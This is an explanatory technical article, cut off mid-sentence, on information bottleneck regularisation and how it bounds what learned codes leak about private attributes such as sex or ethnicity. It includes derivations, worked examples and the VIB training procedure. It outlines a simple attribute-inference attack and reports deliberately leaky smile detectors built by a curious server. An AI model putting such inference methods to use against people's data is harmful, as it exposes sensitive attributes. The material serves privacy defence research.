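# Information bottleneck regularisation as a limit on what learned representations leak about private attributes

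## Learned codes, private attributes and the attacker

Information bottleneck regularisation trains a neural network by adding a penalty to the training objective that grows with the amount of information the network's internal representation carries about the raw input. The aim is for the network to keep what a chosen task needs and discard much of the rest. The principle dates from 1999 and comes from the theory of data compression. Privacy researchers adopted it later because representations often leave the device or organisation that computed them, and whoever receives one can try to infer facts about a person that the task does not need.

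### A smile detector on a phone

Suppose a phone app uses a neural network to detect when its user smiles. The phone takes a photograph but runs only the network's first layers on it. It sends the resulting numbers to a server, which runs the remaining layers and classifies the user as "smiling" or "not smiling". Engineers call this split inference. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) gives two benefits: the device does less computing, and the server never receives the photograph itself.

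The second benefit is only partial. The numbers may still contain information about the person's sex, age or ethnicity, and the server can look for it. Cryptographers call a party "honest-but-curious" if it follows the agreed protocol but tries to learn all it can from the messages it receives. *DecoyFace* (2026), a study of face recognition split between a device and a cloud server, assumes a server of this kind, "trusted for utility but not necessarily for privacy".

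*Variational Leakage* (Atashin, Gündüz and colleagues, 2021) uses letters for the parts of such a situation. The input X is one person's raw data, here the photograph. The encoder is the part of the network that turns X into the code Z, the list of numbers that others can see. In the paper's experiments on faces, this list had 64 or 128 entries. The task attribute U is what the code should let the server predict, here the smile. The private attribute S is another property of the person, which the code should not reveal.

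An encoder can be deterministic, always giving the same code for the same photograph, or stochastic, with random noise that makes the code differ a little from run to run. A stochastic encoder is a conditional probability distribution, P(Z|X). Both kinds take only the photograph as input, so once X is fixed, Z has no further dependence on the smile or the private attribute. Information theorists write this as a chain, (U, S) → X → Z.

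Atashin and colleagues require only that S take a finite number of values. It could be a feature of the face, the person's identity or a political preference. The encoder's designer does not know which of these an attacker will care about, and might hide gender, for example, when the attacker wants to know who the person is. S also does not have to be an explicit entry in the input. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that an attribute is exposed whenever an attacker can recover it statistically from the representation.

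Face recognition systems also store codes in a database, with one code, called a template, for each enrolled person. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEMPER* that anyone who obtains the templates through theft or sharing can infer gender and ethnicity from them, although nobody trained the network to predict either. European data protection law treats ethnic origin as a special category of personal data.

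### What the attacker does

An attribute inference attack needs no special technique. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, write it out in a few lines of pseudo-code, which amount to this:

1. The attacker collects inputs from other people whose private attribute it knows, such as photographs with a label for ethnicity.
2. It runs the encoder on each of them, which gives pairs of a code and a label.
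3. It trains an ordinary classifier on the pairs to predict S from Z.
4. It applies the classifier to the code of a target whose photograph it has never seen.

The labelled examples need not come from the same dataset as the target. In Song and Shmatikov's experiments, the attacker had half as many examples as the designer used for training. Its classifier was a small network with two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units.

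Step 2 requires access to the encoder, and the studies differ in how much access they give the attacker. Atashin and colleagues treat the encoder as public. Song and Shmatikov let the attacker submit inputs and read off codes without seeing the network's parameters, and the interceptor in *DecoyFace* has the same access. Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*, give the attacker the shared codes but no encoder, so it has to get labelled codes from somewhere else. Assuming a public encoder is the cautious choice for a defender, since software shipped in a phone app is hard to keep secret.

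Öztürk and colleagues score the attacker only on people outside its labelled set. This keeps the test fair when codes identify people, because an attacker that already held a labelled code of the target could match the new code to it and read off the label.

Several related threats fall outside this picture. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a given record was in a model's training data. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* that knowing someone was in the patient group of a medical study can reveal their illness. They also use "attribute inference" in a different sense, for an attacker who has an incomplete record from the training data and uses the model to fill in the gap. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) survey this family of attacks on training data in *SoK*. The smile detector's user, by contrast, may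 never have contributed to any training set, and the exposure happens when the phone sends the code.

Reconstruction is different again. There the attacker tries to rebuild the photograph from the code, a more ambitious goal than guessing one attribute.

A penalty in the training objective also fails to protect users if the attacker trains the encoder. In *Honest-but-Curious Nets*, Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz (2021) studied this case, with a curious server supplying the network. They trained smile detectors to secretly encode a person's sex in the single probability that the detector outputs. Smile-detection accuracy stayed at about 92%, while the server could read the person's sex from that probability with 94.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for an ordinary smile detector.

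### Entropy and mutual information

Stating how much a code reveals about S requires a unit, and information theory supplies the bit. The entropy of S measures how uncertain an observer is about S before seeing anything:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

where the sum runs over the possible values of S. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, an attribute with eight equally likely values has 3 bits, and an attribute that everybody shares has none. The conditional entropy H(S|Z) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the observer has seen the code. The mutual information is the difference:

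I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

This quantity, called the leakage, is zero exactly when S and Z are statistically independent. It is symmetric, so the code carries as much information about the attribute as the attribute carries about the code. The mutual information between the input and the code, I(X;Z), is called the information complexity of the code. Some papers use natural logarithms and report these quantities in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

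Real data make the definitions easier to follow. CelebA is a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. Malekzadeh and colleagues counted how often smiling goes together with an open mouth in its training images:

| | Not smiling | Smiling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth closed | 0.386 | 0.122 | 0.508 |
| Mouth open | 0.103 | 0.389 | 0.492 |
| Total | 0.489 | 0.511 | 1.000 |

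Let S be whether the mouth is open. This is hardly a secret, but the calculation would be the same for an illness. Let the code be as small as possible, a single symbol that correctly records whether the person is smiling and nothing else.

Before seeing the code, the observer assigns probability 0.492 to an open mouth and 0.508 to a closed one, an entropy of 0.9998 bits. If the code is "not smiling", the probability of an open mouth falls to 0.103/0.489 = 0.211, and 0.7427 bits of entropy remain. If it is "smiling", the probability rises to 0.389/0.511 = 0.761, and 0.7930 bits remain. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives H(S|Z) = 0.489 × 0.7427 + 0.511 × 0.7930 = 0.7684 bits. The leakage is the drop from the initial entropy, 0.231 bits.

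That is enough to make the attacker much more accurate. Without the code, the attacker's best guess is always "closed", which is right 50.8% of the time. With it, the attacker guesses "open" for smiling faces and "closed" for the others, and is right in 0.386 + 0.389 = 77.5% of cases. Other attributes depend on the smile much less. Malekzadeh and colleagues found 0.024 bits between smiling and heavy makeup, and 0.003 bits between smiling and wavy hair.

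### Scoring an attack

Mutual information is hard to measure when the code is a long list of numbers, so most experiments report how well a trained attacker does. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of targets whose attribute the attacker gets right. It can only be interpreted against a baseline, because an attacker without the code can still guess the most common value every time. Song and Shmatikov attacked the codes of a gender classifier on UTKFace, a set of over 23,000 labelled face images, and inferred race with 62.18% accuracy, compared with 42.52% for always guessing the most common race. On FaceScrub, which has photographs of 500 people, they inferred identity with 33.65% accuracy. This leak is worse despite the lower accuracy, because guessing without the code succeeds only 1.42% of the time.

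Advantage measures how much better an attacker does than random guessing. For an attribute with two values, Zhang and colleagues define it as the difference between how often the attacker announces a value when it is correct and how often the attacker announces the same value when it is wrong. They calculate it for the best possible attacker, with 0 meaning random guessing and 1 meaning that the attacker always infers the value correctly. In the table above, the attacker announces "open" for 79.1% of open mouths and 24.0% of closed ones, an advantage of 0.55. An attacker who always says "closed" scores zero, however common closed mouths are. Yeom and colleagues use the same difference for membership inference. In their experiment, members and non-members are equally likely, so the difference equals twice the probability of a correct answer, minus one.

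Balanced accuracy averages the success rate over the groups, so with two groups a constant guess always scores 50%. Öztürk and colleagues train attackers from four families of classifier and report the balanced accuracy of the strongest. This matters because a weak attacker can make a leaky code look safe. They describe a gender leakage of 52.5% as close to chance.

Some attackers produce a graded score instead of a yes or no, and their performance is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the attribute receives a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Malekzadeh and colleagues found that the output of an ordinary gender classifier predicted race about as well as a random guess, while a classifier they had trained to leak reached an AUC of 0.89.

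The choice of baseline can determine whether a prediction counts as an attack. Francis (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, gives the example of a dataset of professions from which someone predicts the sex of construction workers with 98% accuracy. If 98% of construction workers are men, the prediction uses a fact about the profession and takes nothing from any individual's record. Compared with a baseline of 50%, it would look like a serious breach.

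Francis shows that published work has made this mistake. One well-known study of a model for dosing the drug warfarin reported a 22% improvement over a baseline that ignored what the attacker already knew about the patient. The improvement was only 3% over a better baseline. An attack on the 2010 US census tables inferred race and ethnicity less well than simply guessing the majority group in each census block.

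Francis's point about anonymised tables also applies to codes. If the server already has the user's first name, it can predict the user's sex fairly well, so only the improvement over that prediction counts as leakage from the code. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* therefore compares each attack with a baseline that does not use the representation.

Accuracy, advantage, AUC and mutual information are all averages over a population, so a low value is compatible with near-certain inferences about a few people. In a study of Netflix ratings that Francis cites, the attackers could identify 2 of 50 targets with very high confidence, which might well have looked harmless as an average over all 50.

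### The information bottleneck

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) addresses a problem in lossy compression. Rate distortion theory, the standard theory, finds the shortest code for a given level of error, but someone first has to specify which errors matter. Nobody knows how to write down that specification for speech. The paper instead uses a second variable to define what is relevant. If the words matter, the transcript can be that variable. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, so a code that only has to preserve the words can be very short.

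In the letters of the smile detector, the designer looks for the encoder P(Z|X) that solves

maximise I(U;Z) − β I(X;Z)

The first term measures the code's information about the task, and the second penalises its information about the input, whatever that information concerns. The penalty is weighted by β, so keeping one more bit about the photograph improves the objective only if it adds more than β bits about the smile. When β is zero, there is no penalty for retaining the entire photograph. With a large enough β, the best encoder gives every photograph the same code, which is perfectly private but useless for the task.

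Tishby and colleagues instead minimise I(X;Z) − β I(U;Z), so a larger β in their paper means weaker compression. Dividing their expression by −β gives the form above, with 1/β as the penalty weight. In their reading, a code with I(X;Z) equal to n bits sorts the inputs, on average, into about 2ⁿ distinguishable groups. One bit is enough to separate smiling faces from the rest, while ten bits allow about a thousand groups, enough to distinguish faces by age, sex and ethnicity too. A neural network cannot compute I(X;Z) exactly for photographs, so in practice designers train with an upper bound on it, in a version called the variational information bottleneck.

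The 1999 paper is not about privacy, and in one of its opening examples the information worth keeping is what face images provide about people's names. Work on privacy initially used a related objective, the privacy funnel, in which the designer minimises I(S;Z) while keeping as much information about X as possible. The designer must therefore specify S in advance. Atashin and colleagues argue that this is impossible in most real situations, and they return to the bottleneck objective because S does not appear in it. Training needs photographs and smile labels, but no labels for private attributes. They claim that a code with little information about the photograph can also reveal little about any attribute of the person in it.

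*Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) states that when the data correlate with sensitive attributes, controlling only the size of the code and its relevance to the task does not prevent disclosure. The strictest alternative is perfect privacy, which requires the code to be statistically independent of the sensitive variable. The paper's position is compatible with that of Atashin and colleagues, who promise only to limit leakage. The one-symbol smile code does not achieve perfect privacy, because it holds one bit about the photograph and also reveals 0.231 bits about the mouth.

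## Why limiting what a code says about its input limits leakage

The bottleneck penalty can limit leakage because the encoder receives only the photograph. Anything the code reveals about a person must come through the photograph, so a code with few bits about the photograph cannot contain many bits about the person. This result, the data-processing inequality, is easy to prove and holds for every private attribute. But the limit it gives is too weak for a useful code, so the argument must rely mainly on a second bound.

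### The data-processing inequality

The argument assumes that the encoder computes Z using only X and random noise unrelated to the person, and that the attacker sees Z and nothing else that depends on X.

The proof uses the conditional mutual information I(S;Z|X), which is the information Z gives about S to an observer who already knows X. Under the first premise it is zero, because someone who has the photograph learns nothing more about the person from a noisy summary of it.

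Now take the information that Z carries about the pair (S, X). The chain rule of mutual information allows us to count it in either order, starting with X or starting with S:

I(S,X;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(S;Z|X)

I(S,X;Z) = I(S;Z) + I(X;Z|S)

The last term of the first line is zero, so

I(S;Z) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S)

Mutual information is never negative, and dropping the subtracted term leaves a ceiling on the leakage:

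I(S;Z) ≤ I(X;Z)

The one-symbol smile code is a quick check. It is deterministic, so its information about the photograph equals its own entropy, 0.9997 bits. Of these, 0.231 bits are about whether the mouth is open. The other 0.768 bits are what someone who already knew that would still learn about the photograph from the code.

The proof holds whatever S is. In *Bottlenecks CLUB*, Razeghi, Calmon and colleagues (2022) let the attacker choose any attribute that takes finitely many values and is a deterministic or randomised function of X. S can also be several attributes together, such as age, sex and ethnicity, and the ceiling then applies to what the code leaks about them jointly. If the attributes are independent of each other, their separate leakages add up to at most I(X;Z). So if a one-bit code fully reveals an attribute with two equally likely values, it leaks nothing about any attribute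 independent of that one.

Still, lowering the upper bound on leakage does not guarantee less leakage. Atashin and colleagues point out that a designer who does not know S has no control over I(X;Z|S). The penalty might remove only information about the photograph's background and leave all the information about the person's sex.

I(X;Z) must also be finite to limit leakage. Zheng and Li (2022) note in *InfoCensor* that it can be infinite when a deterministic network processes continuous inputs. Their encoder therefore adds Gaussian noise to the code during both training and use.

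### From bits to attack accuracy

Few people have a feeling for what 0.1 bits of leakage means. Fano's inequality, from the early 1950s, converts it into a limit on how often an attacker can be right. Let k be the number of values S can take and p the attacker's probability of error. Then

H(S|Z) ≤ h(p) + p log₂(k − 1)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The right-hand side is the most information that someone holding the attacker's guess could still need in order to learn the truth: whether the guess is wrong and, if so, which of the other k − 1 values is correct. If the code leaves a lot of uncertainty about S, the attacker has to make errors.

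For an attribute with two equally likely values, H(S) is 1 bit and the last term vanishes, which leaves h(p) ≥ 1 − I(S;Z). Solving this for p requires a computer or a table. Zheng and Li replace h(p) with the slightly larger 2√(p(1 − p)) and obtain a formula that anyone can evaluate:

accuracy ≤ ½ + ½√(1 − (1 − I(S;Z))²)

| Leakage in bits | Highest possible accuracy (Fano) | Zheng and Li's formula |
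|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 56% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 93% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

When the leakage I(S;Z) is near zero, the attacker's gain over a coin flip is limited to about 0.59 × √I(S;Z), so cutting the leakage by a factor of 100 lowers that limit only by a factor of 10.

Zheng and Li also give a bound for attributes with k equally likely values:

accuracy ≤ (I(S;Z) + 1) / log₂ k

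When the private attribute has two values, the denominator is 1 and the bound rules nothing out. It becomes useful when k is large. One of their datasets has Twitter posts by 22 users, and the private attribute is which user wrote the post. If the users were equally likely, a leakage of half a bit would limit the attacker to 34% accuracy by this formula and to 30% by Fano's inequality itself. The formula is much too loose when leakage is near zero, where it allows 22% accuracy although random guessing succeeds only 4.5% of the time.

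The limit on an attacker's accuracy also depends on how common the private attribute is. If one person in ten has an illness, an attacker who always guesses "healthy" is right 90% of the time, and a leakage of 0.1 bits raises the limit only to about 93%.

A related theorem covers attacks of any kind, including attempts to identify the person or to rebuild part of the photograph. Let a₀ be the best success rate without the code and a the success rate with it. Then

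a log₂(a/a₀) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − a₀)) ≤ I(X;Z)

*PAC Privacy* (2022) proved this for data processing in general, using the data-processing inequality. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, use it to protect training data, with X as the training set and Z as the model's predictions. When a₀ is one half, the theorem gives the same limits as Fano's inequality for a balanced attribute. For example, they calculate that at 0.0014 bits nobody can tell members of the training set from non-members with more than 52.21% accuracy.

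The theorem also gives a lower bound on I(S;Z) from an attacker's success at guessing S. Song and Shmatikov identified people on FaceScrub with 33.65% accuracy, against a baseline of 1.42%. Ignoring sampling error, the code must therefore contain at least 1.16 bits about identity.

Öztürk and colleagues use the attacker's log loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability that it assigned to the true value. They prove that the leakage is at least H(S) minus this loss. A loss below H(S) is therefore evidence of leakage, but a loss of H(S) or more is not evidence of independence, since a better attacker may exist.

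Zheng and Li test their codes against one such better attacker, which uses Song and Shmatikov's de-censoring attack. The attacker first trains a separate encoder to predict the private attribute. It then learns to convert the target's code into the features that this encoder would have produced, and infers the attribute from those features. On deterministic codes this usually works better than attacking the code directly. The information limits still apply, because the attacker computes the converted code from Z, and processing Z cannot add information about S.

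### Why the ceiling is too high for a useful code

The data-processing inequality applies to the task attribute as well, so I(U;Z) ≤ I(X;Z). If the task is to recognise handwritten digits and all ten are equally likely, identifying the digit takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so a code that does this perfectly has an information complexity of at least 3.32 bits. An attribute with two values never contains more than 1 bit, so this ceiling does not rule out an attacker inferring any such attribute with certainty. Lowering the ceiling enough to rule this out would destroy the code's usefulness. The smile detector has the same problem, since its task already takes about 1 bit.

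The ceiling on what a code says about its input gives some protection to attributes with many values. Picking out one of 500 equally likely people takes 8.97 bits. By Fano's inequality, a code with 3.5 bits of information about a photograph can be used to identify the person at most about half the time, which is still a high rate.

By the exact equation, the upper bound exceeds the true leakage by I(X;Z|S), which is what the code reveals about the input to someone who already knows the private attribute. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) observes that this gap is closely related to the quantity a designer wants to maximise. If the private attribute is independent of the task, the gap is at least I(U;Z), so each useful bit widens it. The paper nevertheless constrained an even looser upper bound in its experiments and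 found this effective in limiting leakage.

### Subtracting what the task needs

A better bound takes account of what the code's bits are for. If 3.3 of them are busy naming the digit, they cannot also describe something unrelated to the digit. The derivation has three steps:

1. I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;U,Z), because an attacker who receives the true task attribute along with the code has at least as much information as before.
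2. I(S;U,Z) = I(S;U) + I(S;Z|U), by the chain rule.
3. I(S;Z|U) ≤ I(X;Z|U), by the data-processing inequality applied among inputs that share the same task attribute.

Together they give

I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;U) + I(X;Z|U)

The first term is the fundamental leakage, which is what the task attribute alone reveals about the private attribute. This leakage sets limits on useful codes. It depends on the population and the choice of task, and training the encoder does not change it.

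The second term is what the code reveals about the input beyond the task attribute. Atashin and colleagues and *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) both call it the redundant information. It follows from the exact equation of the first proof, with U in the place of S:

I(X;Z|U) = I(X;Z) − I(U;Z)

*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) derives the same identity and builds its training objective on it, penalising the redundant information directly.

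For the one-symbol smile code, the redundant information is zero and the bound is 0.231 bits, which equals the leakage about the mouth. Suppose another encoder also identifies smiles perfectly, but its code contains 1.3 bits of information about the photograph. The redundant information is then 0.3 bits, and the leakage about the mouth can reach 0.53 bits. By Fano's inequality, the attacker's accuracy could be as high as 90%, compared with 77.5% from the smile alone.

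The same identity shows what the bottleneck objective does. Substituting it into the formula that the designer maximises gives

I(U;Z) − β I(X;Z) = (1 − β) I(U;Z) − β I(X;Z|U)

Each bit about the task adds 1 − β to the objective, and each redundant bit subtracts β. For any positive β, the objective therefore improves when the encoder drops a redundant bit and keeps the rest. Once β exceeds 1, task bits also lower the objective, and Razeghi and colleagues warn that the model may then learn a code independent of the input.

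Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, object that one weight controls both penalties. They also prove that two encoders can have the same I(X;Z) but different amounts of redundant information. In the digit example, one code might use 3.32 bits to identify the digit, while another uses the same number to describe its colour, slant and thickness. Both have the same upper limit on leakage, but only the second can reveal the colour. Reporting I(X;Z) without I(U;Z) therefore gives little information about privacy. They propose adding a separate penalty on the information left over within each class. Their aim is to improve predictions, particularly from small sets of medical images, and they do not discuss privacy.

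### Digits in three colours

Suppose each image shows a digit in red, green or blue, with the three colours equally likely and independent of the digit. The digit is the task attribute and the colour is private. Atashin and colleagues use such images in their experiments and expect an attacker to do little better than guess once the redundant information is gone.

Suppose the code has I(X;Z) = 3.5 bits about the image and I(U;Z) = 3.2 bits about the digit. It is good for the task, since the remaining 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the digit are compatible with about 99% accuracy. But the 3.5-bit ceiling on what the code can leak about the colour is useless, because the colour's entropy is only log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

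The sharper bound does limit what the code can leak about the colour. The colour is independent of the digit, so the fundamental leakage is zero, and the redundant information is 3.5 − 3.2 = 0.3 bits. At most 0.3 bits about the colour can leak, which leaves the attacker with at least 1.28 bits of uncertainty. Fano's inequality for three values requires h(p) + p to be at least 1.28, and the smallest error rate that satisfies this is 35%. The attacker can therefore be right at most 65% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Zheng and Li's simpler formula gives a weaker limit of 82%.

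An accuracy limit of 65% is high for a remainder that looks as small as 0.3 bits, but a code can reach it. An encoder could send its 3.2 bits about the digit along with a separate symbol for the colour that is right 65% of the time and otherwise shows one of the two wrong colours at random. That symbol contains 0.3 bits about the colour, so this code has exactly the assumed quantities.

A strict privacy target, such as keeping every attacker below 40% accuracy on the colour, would require the redundant information to be under about 0.014 bits. That is less than half a percent of the information the code contains about the digit.

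Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, had already proved the bound for cases like this one, where the private attribute S is independent of the task U and the code Z keeps everything the input X reveals about the task. Under these conditions, I(S;Z) is at most I(X;Z) − I(X;U). They were studying nuisances, their term for properties a classifier should ignore, such as an object's position or rotation.

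They also proved that the bound cannot be improved in general. If the input fully determines the task attribute, some attribute independent of the task always leaks exactly as much as the bound allows. Their proof constructs such an attribute by giving each input roughly its rank among inputs with the same task label. This rank may not correspond to anything a person would want to hide. In the digit example, the redundant 0.3 bits might describe the slant of the handwriting, and the colour might not leak at all. But the designer cannot count on this without knowing which attribute the attacker wants.

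### What the attacker may know

The bounds hold even if the attacker knows the encoder, because the proofs use the distribution P(Z|X) without assuming that it is secret. Zhu and colleagues state their version for an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows both the mechanism and the distribution of the secret data. However, the random noise drawn for each code must stay secret. If the phone's random number generator is predictable, the attacker can subtract the noise, and the calculated I(X;Z) no longer measures how much the attacker can learn about X from the code.

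Attackers also know things from elsewhere. Call this side information W, and suppose that it has no connection with the encoder's noise. What the code adds to it is still subject to the ceiling:

I(S;Z|W) ≤ I(X;Z|W) = I(X;Z) − I(W;Z) ≤ I(X;Z)

This limits how much the code can improve accuracy, not the final accuracy. If users' first names already make their sex 95% certain, a code that adds 0.1 bits of information about it can raise the accuracy of guessing it to about 97% at most.

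Side information can make a code more revealing than I(S;Z) suggests. Suppose a one-bit code records whether a person in a photograph has either an open mouth or glasses, but not both. If the two attributes are independent and each is present half the time, the code alone gives zero bits about the mouth. But an attacker who knows that the person wears glasses can use the code to tell with certainty whether the mouth is open. This leak is possible even though I(S;Z) = 0. It is still within the limit on I(X;Z), because the attacker gains one bit and the code contains one bit about the photograph.

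A similar version of the sharper bound holds with side information W. Its second term is still at most the redundant information, but its first term becomes I(S;U|W), which can exceed the original fundamental leakage. For example, suppose the task attribute is whether exactly one of the same two attributes holds. A code containing only this task attribute would have no redundant information, but anyone who knew about the glasses could still use it to infer the mouth attribute.

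### What else the attacker may see

The second premise is more fragile. The bounds cover only the code, not anything else computed from the input. If the app also uploads a thumbnail for the user's profile, the attacker can use the thumbnail instead. An error report containing the output of an earlier layer, or a processing time that varies with the photograph, can also reveal private attributes. Reducing the code's information complexity does not limit what these other sources reveal.

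A similar problem arises if the designer overlooks some of the encoder's inputs. Suppose the phone adapts the encoder to its owner using old photographs. The code then depends on those photographs too, and the first premise fails. The designer can repair the argument by including the photographs in X, but I(X;Z) must then cover this larger input, and it may be higher.

An attacker who sees only codes may still see several codes of the same person. If the encoder is fixed and draws fresh noise each time, the codes together contain at most the sum of the information in each. For example, if a balanced private attribute is independent of the task and each code contains 0.01 bits of redundant information, one code limits the attacker to 56% accuracy. Fifty codes can contain 0.5 bits between them, which is enough for 89% accuracy.

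Adding up the separate amounts is no longer safe if the attacker can choose what the device computes next. Zhu and colleagues study this case for a model that answers a long series of queries about the same secret data. Each answer may reveal little by itself, but an attacker who has seen the first answer can design the second query to exploit it. The added leakage then depends on the information in the second answer given the first, which a limit on the second answer alone does not control. In their solution, the data holder tracks what the attacker could have inferred so far and adjusts the noise before every answer. They prove that the total leakage then again grows only in proportion to the number of answers, provided that the answers are the attacker's sole source of information about the secret.

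## Computing the penalty in a neural network

All the limits on leakage depend on I(X;Z), which designers have to replace with an upper bound when they train a network. If the encoder adds Gaussian noise to the code, they can compute this bound for each photograph with one line of arithmetic.

### Why the exact value is out of reach

The information complexity is an average over photographs and their codes:

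I(X;Z) = E[log₂ (P(z|x) / P(z))]

The ratio compares how likely the code z is for this photograph with how likely it is for a random one. The designer knows the numerator because the encoder defines it. The denominator is the average of P(z|x) over all the photographs that users might take, and nobody has a formula for that population. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational information bottleneck*, name two cases where the calculation is feasible, but photographs fit neither. The variables must all be discrete, as in the original work on the bottleneck, or jointly Gaussian.

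Deterministic networks have a further problem, which is that I(X;Z) can be infinite. The photograph completely determines the code, so I(X;Z) equals the code's entropy. Even a single coordinate can hold unlimited detail about the photograph, because a real number has infinitely many digits. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that for continuously distributed inputs, I(X;Z) is infinite for almost every choice of the network's weights. Their theorem covers several common activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers), including the sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU. The plain ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, can be an exception because its output may take only a few distinct values.

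Digital photographs have finitely many possible pixel values, so I(X;Z) is finite, but its exact value is still no help in training. If a deterministic encoder gives each of CelebA's 202,599 photographs a different code, I(X;Z) measured on that dataset is log₂ 202,599 = 17.6 bits, and it changes only when two photographs start or stop sharing a code. Networks learn by gradient descent, which makes small changes to the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and almost every small change leaves I(X;Z) the same. Amjad and Geiger also warn against estimating I(X;Z) from data when the true value is infinite, since the result would mostly reflect the estimator and the dataset.

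Adding continuous noise to the code solves both problems. Suppose one coordinate is a Gaussian signal with variance 1 plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. It contains ½ log₂(1 + 1/0.01) = 3.33 bits about the signal. Reducing the noise's standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 6.64 bits, and the information grows without limit as the noise vanishes. An encoder can also increase the information by making the signal larger while the noise stays fixed, so a useful penalty has to discourage both small noise and large signals.

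### The variational information bottleneck

Alemi and colleagues built the variational information bottleneck (VIB) on this idea. "Variational" means that it uses simpler distributions in place of ones that nobody can compute. Training takes four steps for each input.

The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of the d coordinates of the code. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, d was 256, so the encoder had 512 outputs. The last 256, which gave the standard deviations, passed through a function that makes them positive.

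**Sampling.** The code is a random draw from the Gaussian distribution with this mean and standard deviation. A random draw has no derivative, so gradient descent cannot work out how to adjust the encoder behind it. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, solved this with a technique called reparameterisation. The computer first draws a number ε from the standard normal distribution, which does not depend on the network, and then calculates

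z = μ + σε

Once ε is fixed, the coordinate z = μ + σε is an ordinary function of μ and σ, with derivatives 1 and ε. For example, if μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = −0.6, then z = 0.7. The usual alternative estimates the gradient without writing z this way, and Kingma and Welling found it too noisy to be practical.

A second network, the decoder, receives z and outputs a probability Q(u|z) for each value u of the task attribute. For the digits, Alemi and colleagues used a single linear layer and converted its outputs to probabilities. The prediction error is −ln Q(u|z) for the correct u.

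**Penalising.** The designer chooses a fixed distribution Q(Z) for the codes, called the prior. The usual choice is the standard normal distribution in every coordinate. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the encoder's distribution for this input to the prior:

D(P(Z|x) ‖ Q(Z)) = E[ln (P(z|x) / Q(z))]

The average is over codes z drawn for the input x. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. An encoder that sampled from the prior whatever the input would therefore have a penalty of zero.

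The loss is the prediction error plus β times the divergence. In pseudocode:

```
initialise the encoder and the decoder
repeat until the loss stops improving:
    take a random batch of inputs x with task labels u
    for each pair (x, u):
        μ, σ    = encoder(x)
        ε       = d independent draws from N(0, 1)
        z       = μ + σ · ε            (coordinate by coordinate)
        error   = −ln decoder(u | z)
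        penalty = ½ · sum(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)
    loss = batch average of (error + β · penalty)
    adjust encoder and decoder to reduce the loss
```

One draw of ε per input is enough if the batches are reasonably large. Kingma and Welling used batches of 100.

The prediction error replaces the other half of the bottleneck objective, I(U;Z). The true probabilities of U given a code are as hard to compute as P(z), and the decoder approximates them. An imperfect decoder can only underestimate how informative the code is, so in nats

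I(U;Z) ≥ H(U) − average prediction error

The entropy H(U) does not depend on the network, so training can ignore it. Reducing the prediction error therefore raises a lower bound on how much information the code contains about the task.

Alemi and colleagues wanted better generalisation and more resistance to manipulated inputs, and did not study privacy. For privacy, the phone must send the sampled z, because the penalty does not limit what the noiseless μ reveals. Alemi and colleagues observed that σ shrinks towards zero as β does, so the noise also depends on the penalty.

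### The divergence formula

The penalty line in the pseudocode follows from the formula for the Gaussian density. For one coordinate, the logarithm of the ratio between the encoder's density and the prior's is

ln P(z|x) − ln Q(z) = −½ ln σ² − (z − μ)²/(2σ²) + z²/2

Now average over z. The square (z − μ)² averages to σ², so the middle term becomes −½. The square z² averages to μ² + σ². The noise is independent across coordinates, so their divergences add up:

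D(P(Z|x) ‖ Q(Z)) = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The result is in nats. For a code with two coordinates, μ = (1, 0) and σ² = (0.25, 1), the first coordinate contributes ½(1 + 0.25 + 1.386 − 1) = 0.82 nats. The second contributes nothing because it has the same mean and variance as the prior, so the total is 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits.

Of the 0.82-nat penalty, 0.50 nats come from moving the mean away from zero and 0.32 from making the noise narrower than the prior. These are the two ways to make a code easier to distinguish from the noise.

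Atashin and colleagues print the formula with +d instead of −d, which is the sum of the −1 terms over all coordinates, and Razeghi and colleagues repeat the mistake. Muñoz and Ramele (2026) derive the correct version step by step in *KL Divergence Between Gaussians*. Setting μ = 0 and σ² = 1 checks the sign, because the divergence must then be zero. The wrong sign adds d nats to every result, so the example would come out at 2.82 nats. Training would not be affected, because a constant has no gradient, but anyone who reported the result as a limit on leakage would overstate that limit, by 92 bits for a 64-entry code.

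### Why the penalty is an upper bound

The penalty compares codes with the prior Q(z), whereas I(X;Z) compares them with their actual distribution P(z). The two are related by

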